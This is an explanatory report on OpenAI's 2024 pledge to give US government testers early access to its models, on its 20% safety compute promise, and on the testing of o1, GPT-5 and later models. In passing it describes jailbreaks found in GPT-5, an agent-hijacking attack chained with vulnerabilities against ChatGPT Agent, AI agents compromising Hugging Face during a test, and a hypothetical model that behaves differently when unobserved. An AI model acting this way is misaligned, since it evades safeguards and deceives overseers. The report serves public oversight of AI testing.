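# OpenAI's August 2024 pledge to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model

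## What Altman promised on 1 August 2024, and what prompted it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 1 August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a short message about safety on the social network X. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety, that it was working on an agreement to give a US government testing body early access to its next large model, and that it had voided contract terms that stopped staff from criticising it. Both leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team had resigned in May, and whistleblowers had complained to a federal regulator. Ten days before the post, five US senators had sent Altman twelve questions, three of which were about the same subjects as his three statements.

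### The wording of the post

Altman began with compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that a developer needs to train, run and study AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next* (2024) reproduces his opening lines, in which he recalled a July 2023 pledge and wrote that OpenAI was "committed to allocating at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts". He added that the pledge covered the entire company.

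Altman said OpenAI's team had been working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on an agreement to "provide early access to our next foundation model" (NDTV, 2024). A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which products such as ChatGPT run. Altman said the aim was to advance "the science of AI evaluations".

Altman's last point was about staff. "We want current and former employees to be able to raise concerns", he wrote, as quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). In May, OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms, which barred people from criticising it, and provisions that let it cancel vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. He said OpenAI had never used its right to cancel equity.

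Strictly speaking, Altman made a promise only in the sentence about compute. The sentence about staff describes something OpenAI had already done, and the sentence about the institute describes a negotiation. Neowin's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reveals a new plan to help increase AI* described what the agreement would do "if and when" it took effect. Altman did not name the model, say how long before release the testers would get it, or say what would happen if they found something dangerous.

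### The US AI Safety Institute

The institute (US AISI) was nine months old. The Commerce Department had announced it in November 2023, in the week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the institute's job was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and to give researchers places to test the models. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its public release, was the part that mattered for OpenAI.

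Taking part was voluntary, so the institute could see an unreleased OpenAI model only if OpenAI agreed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government for safety* pointed out that the executive order gave the government no way to punish a developer for withholding a model, or to pull a model that failed a test. The order did require developers to share test results, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) noted, but sharing results gives the government much less than sharing the model. Brookings also described the institute as a temporary creation that Congress had yet to write into law, and a later president could revoke the order behind it. OpenAI and the institute signed an agreement on 29 August 2024.

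### Resignations and warnings, May to July 2024

OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, on 13 May. The next day it announced that Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, was leaving, with a message in which Altman called him "a guiding light of our field" (OpenAI, 2024). As a board member, Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he quickly recanted.

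Jan Leike left at the same time. He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had announced in July 2023 to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. At first, Leike's only public explanation was "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Three days later he said that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Kahn (2024) then reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team had never received the compute it was promised.

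William Saunders, a research engineer, had already resigned in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, in April. OpenAI had also reportedly fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking. At the end of May the company set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise on safety decisions across all its projects. Altman was a member, which did little for the committee's credibility with people who already thought OpenAI was assessing its own safety work. The headline of Morris (2024) gives a fair idea of the reception: "OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old".

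On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, Right to Warn. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including four current employees who signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reported such a risk therefore had no legal protection, and often risked breaching a confidentiality agreement. The signatories asked companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed.

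The Washington Post then published two reports. The first, on 12 July, described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o; the Sun Journal carried it in full. OpenAI had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply its new protocol for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told the paper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the protocol to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

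A member of the OpenAI team that ran the protocol conceded that the tests had taken a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but maintained that a week was enough to complete them. The team had anticipated the problem. In April it agreed with the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. It also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

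The two sides agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it mattered. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of them told the Post that it had failed any test. They objected to the order of events. If a company sets the launch date first, its tests have to fit that date and can hardly delay it. The fallback plan is a decent partial answer because it gave OpenAI something else to ship, but it does not explain why the date could not move.

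The second report, on 13 July, revealed that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they asked the agency to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking out about risks.

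### The senators' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July five senators wrote to Altman: the Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and the independent Angus King. The letter, which the U.S. Senate (2024) published, cites Washington Post reports and Kahn's story about the missing compute. Its twelve questions cover cybersecurity, internal channels for complaints, outside experts and monitoring of models after release. The senators wanted answers by 13 August.

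Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, well ahead of the deadline. Altman posted early the next day. The exchange on the post's three subjects went as follows.

| The senators' question, 22 July | Kwon's reply, 31 July | Altman's post, 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its pledge of 20% of its compute for research on AI safety, and by what steps? | Yes. The pledge covers compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, runs over several years and applies to safety work across the company. | OpenAI is committed to at least 20%, across the company. |
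| 2. Will OpenAI confirm that it will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement binds both sides. | OpenAI voided the terms in May, along with its right to cancel vested equity. |
| 9. Will OpenAI commit to making its next foundation model available to US government agencies for pre-deployment testing? | OpenAI is "moving towards an agreement" with the US AISI on early access. | OpenAI has been working with the US AISI on such an agreement. |

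Kwon answered question 2 directly, with one exception. He also said yes to question 1, but restated the pledge without setting out the steps the senators had asked for. When they asked for a commitment in question 9, he gave a progress report instead.

Kwon barely answered question 3. The senators had asked whether OpenAI would give up any other means of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers, the organised sales in which staff and former staff of a private company can sell their equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so a company could leave a critic's equity untouched and still make it nearly worthless to them. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but he did not mention tender offers.

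He gave more detail on other points, writing that OpenAI had consulted over 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4o. In a later letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan (2024) quote further passages about the "Integrity Line" that OpenAI had opened in March 2024 for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and about its employee handbook, which now told staff that they could report to any government agency.

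Altman's post added little. Its most widely reported item, early access for the US AISI, was already in Kwon's letter. Altman did give a purpose for the access, and he said plainly that OpenAI's contracts had once given it the right to cancel vested equity. But he left out Kwon's qualifications: the compute pledge covered only compute already secured, it was spread over several years, and the end of the non-disparagement terms had an exception for mutual agreements. These omissions made both commitments look broader than what OpenAI had offered the Senate the day before.

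The senators' letter probably explains Altman's timing and his choice of these three subjects. It is weaker evidence of what led to the agreement itself, since OpenAI and the institute may well have been talking before 22 July.

Members of Congress continued to question OpenAI after the post. On the same day, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Altman about the company's employment agreements. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked whether the agreement with the institute would let it delay or halt a release, which Altman had left open.

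### How people read the post

Some coverage treated early access as an attempt to regain trust. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* suggested that it might be part of "a PR and policy push" against critics, and mentioned that a note attached to the post disputed Altman's account of the 20%. TechRadar also saw a possible political motive. *OpenAI endorses three US Senate bills that could shape AI policy* (Louisy, 2024) reported that on 30 July OpenAI had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the US AISI a statutory basis. A company that helps establish an agency in law and then supplies it with models may hope to influence the standards the agency writes. OpenAI spent more than three times as much on lobbying in the first half of 2024 as in all of 2023. Still, TechRadar also found an innocent explanation plausible, and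 the bill was mild. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had described the bill's standards as voluntary when senators introduced it that spring.

A similar pledge in Britain had set a discouraging precedent. In June 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the British government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) called the terms unclear. By the following spring, according to a Politico report summarised by the Center for AI Safety, only Google DeepMind had let the UK's own AI Safety Institute test a model before release. The senators cited a Politico article in question 9. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its word in Britain, because nobody had published the text of a commitment, and readers of the Center's newsletter argued over whether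 a firm one had ever existed.

OpenAI gave a different account of the same months, and the dates support part of it. The company opened its anonymous line in March, before Sutskever and Leike resigned, and voided the non-disparagement terms in May, two months before the senators wrote. IT Brief New Zealand quoted Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, as saying that the company had "consistently supported the mission of the institute". Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the Washington Post that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Outsiders had little evidence to check Bourgeois's claim against. Grassley's staff had asked for the employment agreements twice in July, and his office said on 1 August that OpenAI had not yet provided them.

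Meanwhile, people kept leaving OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published on 26 August, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was counting from outside the company, but Goldman named eight people who had left since the spring, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Those who left included a co-founder, John Schulman. Kokotajlo saw no coordination, just "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could continue similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety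 record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the worry about AGI was overblown, and if they are right, the departures matter less.

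## Early access for the government's testers

Altman's post did not specify the terms of early access, so the agreement with the US AI Safety Institute could have meant very little. OpenAI could have given the testers two days with an unfinished version, barred them from publishing, and released the model whatever they found, all without contradicting the post. The terms OpenAI signed and the testing it then allowed are therefore more informative than the post.

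### The memorandum of 29 August 2024

Four weeks after the post, the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. Altman had offered only early access to one model. The institute and the companies also agreed to study together how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with the UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

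OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the arrangement voluntary, and a memorandum of understanding ordinarily records what two parties intend without legally binding them. NIST announced this memorandum with a summary but did not include the text. The summary does not set a minimum testing period or define a "major" model. It also does not mention any power to delay a release, although Warren and Trahan had asked about this three weeks earlier. The full text may settle some of these points, but the summary alone is not enough to check whether OpenAI has complied with it.

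### The first tests: o1-preview and o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, two weeks after the announcement. It was the first of a new series of models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the launch post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had given the American and British institutes "early access to a research version of this model". It did not say there when the access began, how closely the research version resembled the released one, or what the testers found.

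The full o1 model followed on 5 December. The evidence is much better for this model, because the two institutes published their own account of a joint test. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the release and with the public on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives an overview, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the details in a technical report.

The institutes ran separate tests in three domains: cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with four publicly available models (o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). This comparison was sensible because a new model adds little danger if it can do no more than the models already available. Some tests were simple questions and answers. In others, a scientific expert watched the model work and probed its abilities.

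In the most demanding tests, o1 acted as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the model had done so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in an isolated virtual environment. The software then added the result to the record and sent everything back. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

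For the American cyber test, the agent attempted 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each challenge required exploiting a weakness in a system to recover a hidden piece of text. Some had taken the fastest human team less than ten minutes, and others had taken many hours. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and US AISI counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed transcripts of the attempts.

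In the AI development test, the agent had to make a machine-learning model better or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the most improvement humans had achieved.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cyber challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| The same challenges, average success of a single attempt | US AISI | 35% | 30% |
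| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 was about as capable as existing models, except for some extra ability in cryptography. Its lead of 45% to 35% amounts to four challenges out of 40. The technical report's method gives a standard error of about eight percentage points on each score, so the gap is not large. But o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did, so its lead on this set was probably real, though narrow.

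In biology, o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results. The overview and the technical report give different figures for one UK AISI cyber score, 36% in one and 46% in the other, so that result is best left aside.

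The institutes acknowledged that their tests had limits. They had access to o1 for only a short period, and the version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their own software to help it recover from errors. They also spent far less on running the model than a person would have cost for the same work. All of this could have made o1 look weaker than it was. The test version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. That is not a serious drawback in a test of raw ability, but it means the results provide little evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

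US AISI and UK AISI also warned readers not to take the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested some of the model's capabilities, but the decision to release it remained OpenAI's. The public had even less information on the day of the release. In its system card for o1, which reports safety tests of the model, OpenAI (2024) mentioned that both institutes had tested a version of it but left out the results.

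### Which model was the "next" one?

By date, the next model after Altman's post was o1-preview. But its name suggests an unfinished model, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 calls it "the early version" of o1, which makes the full o1, released in December, a better candidate. GPT-5 is a third candidate. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it said that it was "resetting the counter back to 1" and would continue developing its GPT series separately. Anyone who had read Altman's post as a promise about the successor to GPT-4 could fairly say that it applied not to the o1 models but to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

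Government testers had early access to o1-preview, o1 and GPT-5, so it makes little difference which of them counts as the "next model". The evidence is strongest for o1, because the testers published their own report on it. For o1-preview and GPT-5, the evidence comes from OpenAI, though it would have been foolish for the company to invent a test that a government agency could deny. So on any reasonable reading, OpenAI did what Altman said it was working towards. The memorandum covers more than the post did, since it applies to "major new models" in general.

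### From US AISI to CAISI

OpenAI renewed the voluntary memorandum after a change of government. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that CAISI had early access to the model under a "newly signed, updated agreement" that provides for tests before and after release.

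CAISI and the UK AISI both tested GPT-5's abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, as well as its safeguards. The card's passage on government testing includes results from the UK AISI but none from CAISI. The UK AISI found several jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. One of them got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote on the day of release that it "is being patched". OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. That may be right, but OpenAI decided when GPT-5 was ready, and it released the model before it had finished fixing a flaw the testers had found.

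METR, a nonprofit that also tested GPT-5, raised a different problem with testing just before a release. It was looking for dangers that can arise inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research or being stolen. METR found no significant risk of this kind, but noted that if it had, the best time to act would have been before it received the model. Testers with early access get a model before the public does, but OpenAI's own staff may have been using it for some time by then.

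CAISI's most concrete success came from testing a product OpenAI had already released. ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, operates a computer and browses the web on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the public version. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. The staff at first thought neither would be useful to an attacker because of the system's other protections. They then combined the two with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

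NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements, but the details come from OpenAI, which has an incentive to publicise a problem it fixed quickly. Still, the case is good evidence that the access was more than a formality and that the memorandum's provision for testing after release, which Altman's post had not mentioned, was worth having.

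The testers' access also improved. CAISI had worked with an early and faulty version of o1, but for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it received a version representative of the one OpenAI was about to launch and another that refused fewer requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarises CAISI's findings. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in abilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two kinds of test, but CAISI's experts saw only a marginal gain over the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed it themselves. OpenAI's summaries are a few sentences each and much less informative than the technical report on o1.

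On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* includes OpenAI's August 2024 agreement among the renegotiated agreements. The emphasis had shifted from safety in general to national security. Developers now frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

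NIST reported more than 40 evaluations across all developers, but its wording leaves it unclear whether that total includes tests of models already on the market. Some of the evaluations were of models that remained unreleased, so CAISI evidently does testing that the public doesn't hear about. A system card that mentions no government test is therefore weak evidence that none took place. NIST's summary of the 2024 memorandum mentions no duty to announce tests, and without a definition of "major" it is hard to say which of OpenAI's many releases the memorandum covered.

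### GPT-5.6 Sol and the request to hold back

Until the summer of 2026, the testers could examine an OpenAI model but apparently had no formal means of delaying its release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not worked out the details by the time OpenAI's next model was ready, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported.

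That model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released the model only to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. CAISI evaluated the model, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

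The order was voluntary, and OpenAI described what happened as a request, but it is unclear how free the company was to refuse. Earlier in June, Anthropic had taken two new models offline days after releasing them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI could see what might happen to a developer that released a model the administration was unhappy with. Quartz judged that the restricted release went beyond the voluntary framework because the government had in effect chosen the customers.

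OpenAI complied but objected. It wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this sort of vetting to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had accepted the restriction because it saw this as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, and it wanted a repeatable process for future models.

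This view has some merit, since the administration was improvising and an approved list of customers is an odd way to test a model's safety. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had already criticised the action against Anthropic. He said he had reviewed research on one of the two models and found no risks beyond those of other public models. If the government can hold back a model without publishing its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay is justified.

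But the objection is important, because if testers can never delay a release, the company decides how much a dangerous finding matters. A government review held up a general release by OpenAI for the first time with GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay was 13 days, less than half of the 30 that the order allows. The 2024 post and NIST's summary of the memorandum don't mention any power to delay a release. That power came from the administration's leverage over the company, which is less predictable than a written rule.

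OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, also came late, this time by the company's choice. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its internal safety rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

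OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The incident supports METR's point about timing, because an inspection just before a launch offers little protection against damage done during a test.

CAISI's part in Astra's release is less clear. In August OpenAI had said it was committed to working with governments and safety institutes on models like Astra. *Path to Astra* describes weeks of internal and external testing, but neither it nor the safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names a government tester. Both are summaries, though, and CAISI may well have tested the model under an agreement that was by then two years old.

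## The promise of 20% of computing resources for safety

Government testers could confirm that they had received OpenAI's models, but nobody outside the company can see how it divides up its chips. The exact terms of the compute pledge therefore matter a lot, and OpenAI worded them differently each time. Altman introduced the pledge in his post with "as we said last july", but OpenAI's July 2023 pledge was narrower than the one he described.

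### Three versions of the pledge

OpenAI made the original promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that announced the Superalignment team. The promise concerned one research problem, superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent.

| | Announcement, 5 July 2023 | Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | Altman's post, 1 August 2024 |
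|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of what? | The compute "secured to date" | The compute OpenAI had secured ("at least" 20%) | "The computing resources" ("at least" 20%) |
| By when? | Over the next four years | Over several years | No date |
| For what work? | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety across the company | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon still limited the pledge to compute already secured, but he changed the period from four years to an unspecified number of years and the purpose from superintelligence to safety in general. Altman's phrase "as we said last july" arguably carries the old limits over into his post, but a reader would have had to look up the July announcement to learn what they were.

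Most people missed those limits. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported the pledge in 2023. That summer, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced an interview with Leike by telling listeners that OpenAI was handing over 20% of its computational resources. A year later, the senators wrote of "20 percent of its computing resources", and neither Kwon nor Altman clearly corrected them.

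Some people noticed that the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured so far, and Wiblin raised their point with Leike. OpenAI's compute was growing every year, so a fifth of the 2023 amount might be small compared with a fifth of what the company had later. Leike told Wiblin that the figure covered all the compute OpenAI then had access to or had placed purchase orders for. He thought the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, not with its spending on making models more capable, and said the increase was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". Leike had therefore explained the limit publicly within weeks of the announcement, but in a long podcast that few senators are likely to have heard.

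### How much a fifth could be

The announcement also left the schedule open. A source familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and then the bulk in the fourth.

These readings differ much more than their wording suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's chips can do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023 and 1,000 units a year in the fourth year of the pledge.

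| Reading of the pledge | Units in years one to four | Total | Share of year-four capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's computing at the July 2023 level, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same total, mostly left to the end | 1, 2, 2, 15 | 20 | 1.5% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 200 in year four alone | Over 200 | 20% |

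Someone who knew only Altman's post would expect the 200 units. Under the most generous reading of the 2023 text, OpenAI would owe 20 units in the fourth year, or 5 if the pledge were spread evenly. The real growth may have been faster or slower than in the example. The research group Epoch AI used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that in 2026 the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. A fifth of that would be 340,000 chips. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had in July 2023, so the size of the original pledge is unknown. The New Yorker later wrote that it was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

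There was a reasonable technical case for leaving most of the compute until the end. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and then run it on a huge scale, which would use most of the compute. Before that, it had to learn how to train such a system on tasks that people struggle to judge, how to search it for hidden faults, and whether those searches would catch a model that someone had deliberately trained to misbehave. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was "really ready to just be run at scale". A team following this plan might reasonably use little compute in its first year, provided that it got the compute it asked for.

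### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI gave its research teams a compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects that came up in between. The half-dozen people Kahn interviewed said that the Superalignment team's budget never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

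The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it. It had done some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work afterwards, and no one else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. A sixth said that the shortage had been there from the start. The disagreement affects the explanation for the shortage more than the finding that there was one. If the five are right, the team may have received less compute partly because its most senior member had fallen from favour. If the sixth is right, OpenAI was falling short of the pledge while Sutskever was still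 on the board and co-leading the team.

All these sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, but Leike spoke under his own name. In posts after resigning, he said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He gave no figures, but he had led the team, and ten months earlier he had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" of getting even more than the 20% if he had a good plan for using it.

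In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduced the relevant passages in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Tech Brew repeated the figures from the New Yorker article without separate evidence. Some of the four sources may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier, so the two investigations may not be independent.

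The New Yorker's percentage also has a different base from the pledge. It is a share of OpenAI's total compute, presumably including what the company added after July 2023. That difference is too small to explain the shortfall. For 2% of the total to equal 20% of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months before it disbanded the team, and Kahn's sources made the comparison with July 2023 directly. In the invented example, 1% to 2% would be one or two units in the first year, or two to four if capacity had already doubled, which is still less than the five units a year required if the compute were spread evenly. The figures would be consistent with the pledge only if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute near the end, and nobody has reported such a plan.

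The complaint about old chips is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. A fifth of what OpenAI owned in July 2023 would have been hardware that was ageing by 2024. But Leike had said that the pledge included chips on order, which would have been newer.

According to The New Yorker, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this secondhand account of a private conversation is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with what Kwon told the Senate in July 2024. Kwon maintained that OpenAI was keeping its pledge and had never made it to one team alone, but Murati's reported answer makes sense only if the company owed Leike's team something it could not deliver.

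Although OpenAI did not deliver the compute, the promise presumably helped persuade some people to join the company or stay. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that the pledge showed OpenAI was "really serious about this problem", and told The New Yorker years later that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Whose work counts

Kwon argued in defence that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company. The 2023 documents support him on one point, which is that other teams could also use the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to putting them into use. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might spend much of it on scaling up a method his own team had developed.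 In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort", then corrected himself by adding "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

So OpenAI did not promise 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team alone. The summary at the top of the announcement made it easy to think otherwise, because it mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence.

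Kwon's defence conflicts with the purpose of the compute. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin. He said that fixing jailbreaks and watching for abuse had to continue but belonged to the ChatGPT product, while his job was to solve "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". He meant, for example, a future model that pretends to share its users' aims but behaves differently when unobserved.

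Kwon's and Altman's wording allows OpenAI to count all of its safety work towards the 20%, including the compute it was already using for filters and abuse monitoring. OpenAI could then meet part of the target without adding any compute, which would defeat the purpose of a pledge that Leike had presented as a large increase.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, called Kwon's answer "gaslighting" within days of its publication. As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. After going back to the longer passage in the announcement, he clarified that the pledge was for superintelligence alignment rather than a particular team, but that it still did not cover near-term safety work. He also conceded that OpenAI could put off using any of the compute until 2027 without breaking the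 literal commitment. But he thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute and giving it no plan for when the compute would come.

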